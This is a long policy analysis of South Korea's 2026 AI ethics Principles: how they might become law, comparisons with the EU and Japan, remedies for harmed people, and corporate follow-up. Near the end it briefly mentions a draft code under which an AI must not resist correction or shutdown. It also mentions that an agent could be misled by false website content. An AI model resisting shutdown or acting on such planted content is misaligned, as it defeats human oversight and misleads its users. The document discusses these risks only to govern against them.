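The Principles could gain force without the National Assembly turning them into law. A ministry could copy them into guidance for hospitals, for example, or a public body could make them a condition of a contract. Companies worry about this as well as new legislation. Public bodies have already begun to write standards based on the Principles, but there is much less evidence that ethics principles cause governments to legislate.

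### Why companies expect more regulation

The companies' argument begins with the fact that later guidelines will be based on the Principles. A company that ignores the Principles may find the same content in its own regulator's guidance. Checklists will follow, and according to Lee Gyu-lee, the government plans separate ones for different sectors. Officials drafting a law could then borrow wording that companies have already used and argue that compliance would cost little because most firms already comply.

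For example, a checklist for banks might include the question "Can customers who are refused a loan get an explanation?" The financial regulator could later ask banks to submit their answers, and lawmakers could eventually penalise any bank that answers no. Kakao's worry about training data is an example of the same argument.

The text gives companies some grounds for concern. The joint ministries promise policies and institutions to support the Principles, and they ask the government to set standards and create systems for evaluating safety and performance. A standard with a test is easier to enforce than a principle because an inspector can check whether a product passes. Two of the 50 roles for government and society go further and mention revising laws, one on surveillance and intrusion into private life and the other on explanations that people can understand.

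The ministries caution that the annex adds no new duties. This limits what the Principles mean today, but it does not prevent a ministry or the National Assembly from creating duties separately.

Remarks at the August forum added to the concern. Money Today reported that Lee Ju-hee, a National Assembly member, promised there to monitor how people apply the Principles and to support them through legislation and institutions. That support could as easily mean money for small firms as compulsory audits, and Lee, one of 300 members, cannot pass legislation alone.

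Money Today's machine-translated English version of a remark by the Science Ministry's Kim Kyung-man is poor evidence of a plan to legislate. In it, Kim says that society needs agreed standards "before enacting laws", which suggests that the Principles are a preparation for legislation. Choi Hyo-kyung quotes Kim in Korean as saying that the country already has binding rules in the AI Basic Act but also needs a minimum standard that everyone can accept, which is almost the opposite point. The Korean quotation is more reliable, and it fits the order of events, since the Act took effect seven months before the forum.

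The government's general policy also points away from heavier regulation. Its *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and lists "AI regulatory innovation" among 12 strategic fields. In South Korean policy, "regulatory innovation" usually means removing rules that hold back industry. A serious accident or a change of government could alter that policy.

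### The ministry's reply

Choi Woo-seok of the Science Ministry answered such fears at the forum by saying that proper voluntary compliance would make further regulation unnecessary.

This gives companies as a group a reason to comply, but gives each individual company a weaker one. Suppose 50 companies sell AI hiring tools and 49 check them for bias. A scandal at the remaining company could still lead lawmakers to regulate all 50, including the 49 that paid for checks.

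The ministry has not said how it would measure compliance or what level would be enough. Companies therefore cannot show that they have met the condition, and officials who want new rules can always point to a bad example. Choi's assurance also cannot bind the National Assembly, whose members introduce many bills of their own.

In *AX자율규제, 장식품이 아니라 주력 규제가 돼야* (2026), Lee Sang-jik, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, proposes a system of "co-regulation" that would fill part of this gap. The government would set standards and supervise their use, self-regulatory bodies would check compliance, and companies would remain responsible for their conduct. Lee argues that self-regulation should become the main way of regulating AI, because laws take too long to pass and officials know less about the technology than companies do. Lee wants this system to find risks that the law misses, rather than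 to reduce regulation.

Such a system would produce the evidence of compliance that the ministry's argument needs. It would also make the Principles less voluntary, since a company would find it hard to refuse a standard that the government supervises and an industry body checks.

Some companies see the Principles as a way to reduce uncertainty. Kakao's Kim Kyung-hoon said that companies had been waiting for a national standard to apply to AI development and risk management, according to Kim Mi-jeong. One national text is easier to follow than overlapping guidelines. It also helps companies anticipate what a future law might require and design products accordingly. Both the companies that welcome the Principles and those that fear them are therefore relying partly on the prediction that later rules will resemble the text.

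### The debate in the business press

The Financial News, a South Korean business daily, published two opinion pieces on this question. Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026), an editorial from the day of the announcement, called the Principles timely but warned against using ethics as "a pretext for regulation". It argued that South Korea would fall behind in a race led by the United States and China if it treated AI as a threat from the outset. The editorial acknowledged that the Principles are voluntary, but cautioned against underestimating their influence, because later standards, policies and guidelines will use them as their main reference. It also reported industry's concern that the Principles could become detailed rules imposed before any harm occurs.

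A week later, Cho (2026), an editorial writer at the newspaper, took a calmer view in *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'*. Cho accepted that the Principles could shape checklists and changes to the law, but called South Korea's standards "softer than they may seem". Cho's main evidence was that the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI, while the AI Basic Act uses "high-impact", a more neutral term that Cho considers a compromise between civic groups and industry.

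The choice of term is weak evidence, because a company's costs depend on its duties rather than the category's name. The duties for high-impact AI resemble those the EU's law sets for high-risk systems. The low maximum fine and the grace period would have supported Cho's point better.

Cho also urged companies to treat ethics as an investment, citing Meta, which agreed to pay up to US$18 billion over ten years to settle lawsuits by American states over harm to teenagers. The settlement shows that ignoring harm can be very expensive under existing laws, but it does not help predict whether a voluntary text will become law. Cho largely agreed with the companies on that question, predicting that AI ethics standards will change more often and become stricter.

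Not every business newspaper raised concerns about regulation. The Electronic Times praised the Principles for respecting the private sector's autonomy, and its editorial did not mention the possibility of later regulation.

### How a soft norm can gain force

People could come under pressure to follow the Principles in at least five ways, but only legislation would make them binding on everyone.

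| Route | Source of pressure | Use in South Korea by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sector guidelines | Expectations of a regulator or employer | Yes; a public funding agency adopted its own version in September |
| Public procurement | Loss of government contracts | In the AI Basic Act for impact assessments; no known use for the Principles |
| Certification | Customers who ask for a certificate | Voluntary schemes only |
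| Court rulings | Damages for negligence | No known ruling |
| Legislation | Fines and official orders | Some overlap between the 2020 Standards and the AI Basic Act; no known law based on the Principles |

**Sector guidelines** are the fastest route to binding rules. On 7 September, two weeks after the government announced the Principles, the National Research Foundation adopted seven principles of its own. The foundation, which funds academic research, will apply them to the AI it develops and uses to manage that research. Park Hee-beom (2026), in *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시*, reports that the foundation's text refers to the three national values and the seven national principles. Foundation employees may now find the same ideas harder to ignore, because their employer can give them instructions, whereas the national Principles are not binding.

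In November, the Interior Ministry issued design standards for public AI services. Han Jeong-ho (2026), in *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다…행안부, 공공 AI 서비스 기준 마련*, reports that under these standards, a service should first explain its role and what it can help with. People should then decide for themselves whether to provide information, and check important matters before making a choice. These standards closely resemble the national principles of human-centeredness and transparency. But the Interior Ministry already had its own principles, so the similarity does not prove that it took these ideas from the national text.

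These examples concern the public sector. Guidelines for private companies could have more effect in fields with a powerful regulator. The Financial Services Commission, for instance, published a guide to AI in finance in 2022. Banks have good reason to follow such guidance even without a penalty, because the same authorities license and inspect them. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University would prefer industries and companies to write the detailed codes themselves. That would give companies more control over the content, although a regulator could still adopt an industry code later.

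Public procurement puts pressure only on companies that want to sell to the state. A ministry buying a chatbot could require bidders to complete the self-checklist, and a company that refused could not win the contract, though it would have broken no law. The AI Basic Act already uses a procurement preference to encourage impact assessments. Extending that preference to the Principles would be simple, but officials have not announced a plan to do so.

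Under Article 30 of the Act, the government supports the testing and **certification** of safe and trustworthy AI. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, has offered a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI since 2023. The certificate's requirements come from a developer guide that draws on the 2020 Standards, so certification has already turned ethics principles into technical tests. A certificate can become necessary in practice if enough large customers ask for it. If a hospital group bought only certified software, for example, its suppliers would have little choice but to get certified, even though the certificate would remain legally voluntary.

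Checklists have also remained voluntary so far. In June 2022, the Science Ministry, KISDI and the association held a forum on self-regulation that discussed an ethics checklist for chatbots made by the start-up ScatterLab, according to Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. ScatterLab had suspended its chatbot Iruda in January 2021 after it made offensive remarks about minorities. The privacy regulator had then fined the company 103.3 million won under privacy law for misusing personal messages. The AI Basic Act did not later make ethics checklists compulsory. This is one piece of evidence against the fear that a checklist soon becomes a legal requirement.

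**Court rulings** could give the Principles force without any decision by the government. Under South Korea's Civil Act, a person who causes harm through negligence must pay compensation. A judge has to decide what a careful company would have done, and may look at published standards. Suppose a medical AI misses a tumour because the provider never tested it on the type of scanner the hospital uses. The patient could cite the annex, which advises providers to check performance under varied conditions, as evidence that the provider should have foreseen the problem.

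The provider would reply that the Principles are voluntary and that the annex creates no new duties. This is true of the Principles, but the duty to take care comes from the Civil Act, so a judge could treat the annex as evidence of good practice without treating it as law. Its value as evidence would be limited because the roles are vague, and the annex does not specify how many scanners a provider should test. There is no known ruling on the Principles or the 2020 Standards, so it is hard to estimate how much weight a court would give them.

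**Legislation** is the route that companies fear most, and the 2020 Standards provide the best domestic test of it.

### From the 2020 Standards to the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act four years and three days after the government presented the 2020 Standards. Some of the Act's content matches that of the Standards. The Standards recommended that providers tell people in advance how a product uses AI and what risks this involves. Article 31 of the Act requires advance notice that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. A company that read the Standards in 2020 would have had some warning of this duty.

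But the government was already planning legislation. On 24 December 2020, one day after it presented the Standards, it released *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap of 30 tasks for changing AI laws, institutions and regulations. The roadmap drew on a year of discussion, so officials must have worked on it while others were drafting the Standards. It mentions unfair algorithms, inequality and job losses, and cites an Amazon hiring tool that was biased against women. A member of the National Assembly had also introduced an AI bill in July 2020.

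Much of the Act has little to do with the Standards. The Act sets a computing threshold for large models and requires foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, and the Standards contained nothing like either provision. Two of the ten requirements of 2020, solidarity and respect for diversity, did not become specific duties for companies.

Foreign laws provide another explanation for the Act. Yang describes it as a mixture of Europe's emphasis on fundamental rights and America's promotion of industry, with more weight on industry. Even the duty to give notice had other possible sources. The OECD's 2019 recommendation also says that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the EU's AI Act includes a similar duty.

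The Standards may have helped officials and lawmakers agree on terms and made the duty to give notice less controversial. But South Korea would probably have passed an AI law without them, given the roadmap, the bills and the EU's example.

### The European Union

The EU provides stronger evidence that the wording of a voluntary text can end up in law. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements:

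- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

The group also wrote an assessment list, which more than 350 organisations helped to test. In April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act. In the explanatory memorandum, it said that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, and it mentioned the 350 organisations. It added that many careful companies already met these requirements. South Korean companies fear almost exactly this sequence: principles, then a checklist, then a law whose drafters cite earlier voluntary practice.

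The Act took effect in August 2024, more than five years after the guidelines. It made human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness legal requirements for high-risk systems. It left environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes, so only part of the guidelines became binding.

The memorandum shows where the Commission found much of the AI Act's content, but the decision to legislate had other causes. In July 2019, three months after the guidelines were published, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation while seeking election as the Commission's president. The European Parliament had asked for laws on robots in 2017, before the expert group existed. The Act also builds on the EU's long tradition of regulating product safety and personal data.

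*Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, says that codes of ethics in Europe are turning into "semi-binding law", whereas Article 27 of South Korea's AI Basic Act only empowers the government to establish ethical principles. This contrast is fair as a description of current law. A developer of general-purpose AI in the EU can use an official code of practice to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, so signing the code has a legal benefit. A South Korean company gains no similar benefit from following the Principles, though lawmakers could create one by amending the AI Basic Act.

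### Japan

Japan published its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, a month before the EU's guidelines. Japan's document also contained seven principles, on subjects including privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. In 2021, an expert group at the economy ministry concluded that Japan did not yet need binding rules covering all uses of AI. The government instead published more detailed guidance, and in 2024 it combined several texts into one set of AI guidelines for business.

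Japan passed a general law on AI in 2025 that mainly promotes research and use. It directs companies to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give advice, but the law contains no fines. In 2026, the government was still relying on a voluntary approach as it drafted its "comply or explain" code on transparency and intellectual property.

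In more than seven years, Japan's principles have led mainly to further guidance. Japanese companies still have to obey ordinary laws on copyright, personal data and product safety, and they may feel strong pressure to follow official guidance even without fines. But Japan's experience shows that ethics principles do not inevitably lead to binding duties.

### What the precedents show about cause

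In all three cases, voluntary principles came before a general AI law. That order alone is weak evidence that the principles led to the laws. A government worried about biased hiring tools can publish principles within months but may need years to pass a law, so the principles will come first even if they have no influence on the law.

The cases differ most in what governments wanted. The Commission's leadership wanted binding rules and used the guidelines as a source. Japan's government preferred guidance and wrote more of it. South Korea's government planned principles and legislation at the same time. Whether principles become binding therefore appears to depend more on political intentions than on the existence of an ethics text, although three cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in legal tradition.

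The European case also suggests that voluntary principles can strongly influence the content of a law that lawmakers were going to pass anyway. That content can matter to a company as much as whether the law exists, as in Kakao's concern about training data.

The Principles differ from all three precedents because they follow a binding AI law. After the 2020 ethics text, companies had years to prepare for the first legal duties. The government can now move faster because it can add new areas to the list of high-impact AI by presidential decree, without a vote in the National Assembly. If officials decided that AI in university admissions violated the fairness principle, for example, they could bring it under the existing duties. The Science Ministry could also use ideas from the Principles when it revises its guidelines on the Act, because many of the Act's duties are broad enough to need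 interpretation. However, a decree or guideline must stay within the Act, so a new duty, such as regular bias checks for every AI product, would need an amendment.

Not all of the amendments proposed in 2026 would make the rules stricter. In July, National Assembly member Kim Woo-young introduced a bill to relax part of the duty to label AI-generated content. That duty is one of the few in the Act that closely match the transparency principle.

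## Do the Principles protect people harmed by AI?

The Principles describe how companies should treat people harmed by AI, but someone a company ignores cannot enforce them. They have to rely on privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination or liability law, all of which have gaps where AI is involved. Civic groups raised this problem at the August forum, and the final text meets some of their demands.

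### The civic groups' case

According to Kim Mi-jeong, the groups wanted the text to treat affected persons as people who exercise rights, not only as people to protect. When something goes wrong, a person with rights can ask what happened and demand a correction instead of having to wait for the company to notice the problem.

Affected persons also have less bargaining power than customers. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but a job applicant or hospital patient does not choose the AI used on them and may not know about it. The vendor may therefore lose no sales if it treats them badly.

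Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, a South Korean research and campaign group, explains the idea in an interview, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026). The law of damages deals with victims, who must prove that someone's conduct caused their harm. Chang considers this very difficult with AI, and would therefore give people rights before any harm occurs. These rights would let them learn that an AI system applies to them, get an explanation, object, contribute to impact assessments, and refuse the system. Chang concedes that it is still unclear how an individual could refuse a system that works on whole populations.

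Chang also describes what happens without such rights. When public bodies that used AI in hiring were asked why they had rejected a candidate, they said only that another company had supplied the tool and that the tool had given the candidate a B.

Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy told the forum that ethics principles exist to cover what the law does not. This is a strong argument for demanding principles, because the ministries could have asked a lot of companies without exposing them to fines. Companies would answer that later rules may copy the principles, so even a voluntary request could become expensive.

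### What the civic groups obtained

In the table, "refused" means that a request is missing from the final text. The ministries have not published reasons for leaving requests out.

| Demand | What the final text contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use (Lee Ji-eun) | Providers should let both users and affected persons know | Met |
| Remedies for harm (Lee Ji-eun) | AI actors should ensure an effective remedy; providers should offer a quick way to request one | Met in general terms |
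| Accessibility by name (Hong Yoon-hee) | A sentence on access for everyone, which the annex labels "accessibility" | Largely met |
| A right to object (Lee Ji-eun) | Enough explanation to object or request a review | Partly met |
| Participation in decisions (Lee Ji-eun) | A right to take part in discussions about AI | Partly met |
| Affected persons as holders of rights (civic groups) | A broad definition, but few explicit rights | Partly met |
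| More than a declaration, with joint work in each sector (Yoon Myung) | Suggested roles and plans for sector guidelines; no joint body | Partly met |
| A word other than "inclusiveness" (Hong Yoon-hee) | The same heading | Refused |
| Public support for data on disabled people and minorities (civic groups) | No such role | Refused |
| Independent audits inside companies (Lee Ji-eun) | No such role | Refused |

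Choi Hyo-kyung reported that the accountability principle was already in the second draft, so the forum may not deserve credit for every demand that was met.

The wording on objections, which appears only in the annex, is weaker than it looks. The joint ministries ask providers to set up a way for people to get the information they need to object, but they do not ask anyone to receive the objection, reconsider the decision or reply by a certain date. If a lender's AI misread an applicant's income, the applicant could discover the mistake, complain and hear nothing. The lender should correct its faults under the accountability principle, but it would have to accept that it had made a mistake before it could do so.

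Only two of the 20 sentences recognise a right, one to control one's own personal data and the other to participate in discussions about AI. The right to participate is only a right to be heard. For example, patients could comment on a hospital's plan to use diagnostic AI but would have no vote on whether the hospital buys it.

Hong Yoon-hee's objection to "inclusiveness" is about the same distinction. People who are included by others depend on their goodwill, unlike citizens with a right to access. The final text leans towards goodwill on access, since it calls only for an effort and its annex describes disabled and older people as needing suitable support. Still, a new heading would not have made any app easier for a blind person to use. Accessibility standards could do more, if the government produces them.

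The missing audit is the greatest loss for affected persons. Under the final text, providers mostly check themselves, and they have little commercial reason to look hard for harm to people who are not their customers. Because small firms might have struggled to pay for an audit, the ministries could have suggested it only for large companies, which would have fit their principle that powerful actors should bear more responsibility.

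The groups also asked the ministry to explain objections and remedies in its planned guide. The guide could still include, for example, a time limit for replying to complaints. On the day of the announcement, Financial News reported continuing calls for clearer procedures. A coalition of civic groups then organised a forum on AI accountability for 6 November, according to Digital Justice Network, a digital rights group.

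### Why the remedy sentence gives nobody a claim

A legal claim is a demand that a court can enforce. It needs a basis such as a statute or a contract, and the Principles are neither. If a diagnostic AI misses a patient's tumour, the patient can cite the Principles' sentence on remedies when asking the vendor for compensation. But if the vendor refuses, a court cannot order it to pay based on that sentence.

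The sentence also doesn't specify details a court would need, such as whether the hospital or the vendor should pay, which losses count, and how long the patient has to seek compensation.

If a company promised in a contract to follow the Principles, a customer might sue for breach of contract, although the Principles' general wording would make the breach hard to prove. Most affected persons could not sue this way because they have no contract with the company.

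### What a harmed person can use instead

Privacy law contains the right closest to what the civic groups wanted. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act took effect on 15 March 2024. If a fully automated system processes someone's personal data to make a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, that person can refuse the decision or demand an explanation, according to a newsletter from the law firm Hwawoo, *「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024). The regulator's draft rules also covered requests for a review.

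The main limit is the phrase "fully automated". Asia Business Daily's *Building Privacy Protection Safeguards in AI Development* describes the right as covering decisions made without human intervention. An employer could argue that its rejections fall outside the article because a recruiter approves each one. A person also cannot refuse a decision based on their consent, a contract or a specific law, though they can still ask for an explanation. The article excludes automated decisions that government agencies make under general administrative law.

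A recruiter's approval should not always be enough to avoid responsibility. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, discusses the same defence under the AI Basic Act in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). Lee argues that if staff simply copy the AI's ranking, a human name on the form will hardly show that the AI did not decide the outcome. The privacy law could sensibly be read the same way, but a rejected applicant cannot count on that. According to Chang, Europe's data protection law had a similar problem, because even slight human involvement could defeat a claim. The EU's later directive on platform work dropped the word "fully".

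Privacy law also allows claims for damages, and a company that breaks it has to prove that it was not at fault. ScatterLab, the developer of the chatbot Iruda, used messages from about 600,000 people without proper permission. In August 2025, more than four and a half years after the company suspended Iruda, a court ordered it to compensate people whose data it had misused. The ruling concerned the use of the data and provided no remedy for the minorities whom Iruda had insulted.

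**Consumer law** helps people who bought or used a service. They can complain to the Korea Consumer Agency, which offers mediation that costs much less than a lawsuit. A rejected job applicant is not the software vendor's consumer, so this route is of little use in hiring.

South Korea has no general **anti-discrimination law**, so protection is uneven. Separate laws cover disability, and sex and age in employment. Disabled people have the strongest protection. Once they show unequal treatment, the other side must prove that disability was not the reason or that the treatment was justified, and a court can order the discrimination to stop. Other victims can complain to the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, but it can usually only recommend a remedy. Pressian's *인권위, 포괄적 차별 금지 '평등법' 찬성 의견* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the Commission supported a comprehensive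 "Equality Act" and urged the National Assembly to make progress on it.

**Liability law** covers the widest range of harm. The patient with the missed tumour could sue the hospital or the vendor for negligence. A claim under the Product Liability Act is easier for victims because they have to prove only a defect, not negligence. The Act defines a product as movable property, so it clearly covers a surgical robot but may not cover diagnostic software that a hospital uses online.

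In either case the patient needs evidence, and the company may not have it. Chang recalls that when the privacy regulator asked how many children under 14 were in Iruda's data, the developer replied that it had not recorded this. Victims would benefit if companies followed the annex's advice on keeping records.

A harmed person can also report a company to the Science Ministry. The AI Basic Act lets the minister investigate complaints about transparency, safety or high-impact AI, according to Shin & Kim. An investigation could stop the conduct and uncover evidence, but it would not compensate the victim. Few complaints are likely to lead to an investigation during the grace period.

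Staffing is another obstacle. In October 2026, all eight employees responsible for high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency, which supports the ministry, also had other duties. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reports that under the agency's plan, high-impact AI made up about 30% of their workload. If that applies to each employee, the agency has the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff doing this work. Its president told lawmakers that the agency would consider hiring more.

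People can challenge a public body's decision through ordinary administrative appeals and lawsuits. A new law on AI and data in public administration, due to take effect on 28 August 2026, gives officials a legal basis for using AI in decisions. Herald Business's *AI가 내린 행정결정, 이의제기 어떻게?* (2026) found the law's procedures for explanation, objection and human review inadequate. Electronic Times reports that speakers at a 1 September meeting of administrative law specialists also said public bodies should be able to explain AI decisions and let people contest them.

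### The Human Rights Commission and the AI Basic Act

The Commission's interest in AI grew partly out of a complaint by Chang's institute about the chatbot Iruda. The Commission dismissed the complaint because Iruda was not human, but the institute kept pressing it to take a position on AI.

The Commission later issued guidelines on AI and human rights and asked several ministries and regulators to follow them. It warned that affected people were not guaranteed a chance to express opinions or take part in decisions about AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*. In 2025, it urged the National Assembly to be cautious about a bill to suspend the AI Basic Act's regulatory duties for three years (MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025)).

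Its most detailed criticism came in December 2025 and concerned the draft Enforcement Decree. Fifteen organisations, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, summarised it in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. The Commission wanted the government to:

- protect job applicants, patients and loan applicants through the duties on operators of high-impact AI;
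- treat emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as high-impact AI;
- apply the safety duties to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the proposed threshold;
- make operators keep documents for ten years instead of five;
- require a new impact assessment before a major change to a system;
- remove exceptions to official investigations that the Act itself did not authorise;
- narrow the exemption for defence and national security;
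- include human rights experts on the national AI committee.

The proposal on documents would matter directly to victims. The Civil Act lets a person sue up to ten years after a wrongful act, but an operator that keeps records for only five years could have destroyed the evidence by then.

The criticism about affected persons is well founded. The Act defines them and makes it a basic principle that they should receive clear and meaningful explanations, according to a legal analysis by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. But its duty to give notice protects users, and none of the article headings in KLRI's edition of the Act mentions remedies or affected persons. A report by the digital rights group Jinbonet, published by APC (2025), lists inadequate rights and remedies among the Act's main faults.

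Chang says the worst problem is that the Act's duties do not apply to hospitals and employers using another company's AI. A patient therefore cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital. By contrast, Chang says, EU law also places duties on organisations that use AI. South Korean medical law partly fills this gap by requiring doctors to explain operations and some other serious treatments.

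The ministry's public answer was general. When it released the draft in November 2025, it said the Decree reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. There is no known point-by-point reply to the Commission. The final Decree kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so the government rejected at least that recommendation.

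The 15 organisations suspected that the ministry had listened mainly to companies. They pointed to a meeting it held on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed, but admitted that they did not know what participants had discussed. The meeting is weak evidence of bias, and a better reason to doubt that the consultation changed much is that the Principles contain no specific protection for people affected by AI.

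Civic groups have made some progress since then. An amendment in force since July 2026 guarantees "AI-vulnerable groups" a say in government policy, and the ministry's draft rules included job seekers among these groups, Shin & Kim report. Neither gives job seekers a right to challenge an employer's decision.

Other proposals would go further. According to An Se-jun, a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Electronic Times reports that in September the broadcasting and communications regulator announced plans for a law that would let users of AI services refuse AI and demand explanations. If the law protects only users, rejected job applicants will still have to rely on Article 37-2.

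## Are the Principles likely to change what companies do?

On the day of the announcement, critics told the Korea Times that the Principles would have little practical effect. The critics are probably right about the text alone, but companies are more likely to change what they do if someone turns the Principles into specific tasks and checks the results. Kakao and some public bodies had begun this work by early December 2026, but there was no sign that the Science Ministry had released any of the tools it promised.

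### The criticism in the Korea Times

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee Gyu-lee that the Principles have no sanctions behind them. Choi wanted the private sector to write concrete codes of conduct for each field, and did not ask for sanctions.

The unnamed industry official had a different reason for doubt: companies developing AI already had to do most of these things.

It is hard for both criticisms to be right about the same principle, because a company that can't tell what a principle involves can't know that it already complies. For example, under the sentence on preventing unjust discrimination, one vendor of hiring software might check its scores for bias once, before release, while another checks every month for each age group. Both could say they were already doing what the government wanted. The official's point is stronger where the law already sets specific duties,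 as it does for much of privacy.

### What a common reference is worth

According to Kim Mi-jeong, companies at the August forum welcomed a national text because it could reduce uncertainty.

The Principles can be useful as a common reference even without sanctions. An engineer who wants an extra month to test a product for bias can point to a national standard instead of a personal opinion. A hospital comparing three diagnostic systems can ask all three vendors about the same seven subjects. But the Principles do not specify how much work on each subject is enough, and most of the cost depends on that.

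The uncertainty is hardest on small firms. The annex suggests 41 roles for providers. If one employee of a five-person start-up spent half a day on each, the work would take about a month, and the start-up would still not know whether it had done enough. This is why Kim Hyun-joo of the software association KOSA asked for a detailed guide and an online advice channel.

A guide could cheaply answer common questions for thousands of firms, and an advice channel could handle unusual ones, such as whether a tutoring app that recommends a study plan needs a teacher to review each plan.

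In May 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator published a self-checklist for AI developers and operators, *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표*, which combines legal duties with recommendations and gives a telephone number and website for questions. The Science Ministry could do the same, provided its checklist clearly separated duties under the AI Basic Act from voluntary suggestions. Otherwise, a small firm might spend its limited time on a suggestion and miss a duty.

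### What had followed by December 2026

The table shows the status of the tools the Science Ministry promised in August, and of other follow-up. The ministry's guide was due in the second half of the year, so it was not yet late.

| Follow-up | Responsible or proposed by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory guide | Science Ministry | Due by the end of the year; no known publication |
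| Self-checklists, including versions for different sectors | Science Ministry | No known publication |
| Teaching materials | Science Ministry | No known publication |
| Online advice channel | Requested by KOSA | No known plan |
| Codes of conduct written by industries | Suggested by Choi Kyoung-jin | No known code based on the Principles |
| Korean code of conduct for AI systems | Proposed in a newspaper column | No known draft |
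| Design standards for public AI services | Interior Ministry | Issued in November |
| Principles for managing research | National Research Foundation | Adopted in September |
| Rules for AI agents | Kakao | Published in October; checklist due by the end of the year |

Slow progress would not be unusual. In February 2022, 14 months after it presented the 2020 Standards, the ministry launched its AI Ethics Policy Forum, which discussed how to put them into practice.

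Other organisations already offer some teaching material. In July 2026, a month before the Principles, LG AI Research and UNESCO presented a free online course on AI ethics, open to anyone worldwide, according to Lee Na-yeon's *LG-유네스코, 전 세계 무료 AI 윤리 강좌 선보인다* (2026).

In a September column for the news site iNews24, An Se-jun argued that the Principles had set a direction and that the government, industry and academics should now specify what an AI may and may not do. The proposed Korean code would govern the behaviour of AI systems, not companies as Choi Kyoung-jin's industry codes would. An pointed to a draft code from Microsoft, under which an AI must not resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Rules like these are easier to test than a general principle because a tester can, for example, tell a system to stop and see whether it does.

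### Two public bodies, two kinds of follow-up

The Interior Ministry has produced the most detailed follow-up so far. Han reports that its design standards for public AI services draw on both the AI ethics principles and the ministry's own principles for the public sector. The standards apply first to conversational services, such as chatbots that answer questions about benefits.

The ministry divided the material into 29 design standards, with 99 detailed requirements and 148 items to check. It classed 80 of the requirements as compulsory and 19 as recommended. One standard requires the AI to say at the start of a conversation that it is an AI, which turns the broad idea of transparency into something an inspector can check.

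Han gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to compare housing support schemes for young people. The chatbot first explains why it needs to know where the person lives. If the person agrees to share this, it lists the eligibility rules, benefits and conditions, with sources. People who do not want to use AI can use a human adviser or another route.

These standards apply to public bodies, but companies build many of the services that public bodies use. A supplier will probably have to meet the compulsory requirements to keep these customers, whatever it thinks of the Principles. The ministry plans to add accessibility standards by February 2027 and to cover AI agents later.

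The National Research Foundation followed up with principles under the same seven headings as the national text, but it told Park Hee-beom that it did not yet use AI in any of its work. In August, it had received a certificate as an "AI ethics compliance institution" from the National Information Society Agency. Writing rules before buying a system is sensible, because the rules can influence the purchase. But neither the rules nor the certificate is evidence of changed conduct, and anyone who measures success by the number of principles adopted would still count this case.

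### Kakao's rules for agents

The clearest response from a private company came from Kakao, which had objected to the passage on training data. At its developer conference on 13 October, Kakao presented new ethics principles and a guide to applying them. Financial News reports that the company used the three national values and seven principles as its main criteria and adapted them to its services.

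The guide concentrates on agents. It sorts their risks into five areas:

- who is in control;
- the agent's goals;
- its permissions;
- the data and other resources it draws on;
- its interactions.

Under such a scheme, developers of an agent that books restaurants might ask whether the user can cancel a booking before the agent pays, whether the agent can open the user's private messages, and whether false information on a restaurant's website could mislead the agent. Kakao links each area to safeguards such as human oversight, emergency controls and limits on access.

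A checklist turns this into a three-stage routine. Staff identify a service's features, screen it for risks, and then check and judge the safeguards. Kakao planned to start using the checklist by the end of 2026. It will also cover risks to children, drawing on a classification that the OECD and UNICEF use.

This is what supporters of a common reference hoped for, but the Principles may not be the only cause. Kakao set up the ethics subcommittee that prepared the rules, with seven outside advisers, in July, before the government approved the final text of the Principles. It also had a separate reason to act, the spread of AI agents. The Principles probably influenced the rules' content more than the decision to write them.

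The rules also leave Kakao to judge its own compliance. The Financial News report does not mention any plan to publish completed checklists, any consequences for a service that fails, or any disclosure of training data. A company that writes its own rules from general principles can develop the parts it agrees with and say less about the rest.

### LG's earlier principles

LG's example supports the industry official's claim that large companies were already doing some of this work. The company announced its own AI ethics principles on 24 August 2022, exactly four years before the government announced the national ones. LG (2022) named five values: respect for people, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. Bae Kyung-hoon, now the science minister, headed LG AI Research at the time.

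LG also created a task force to look for ethical problems during research and development, and planned to form a working group of ten affiliates and write guidelines for particular fields by 2023. It said it did not intend the principles to regulate researchers.

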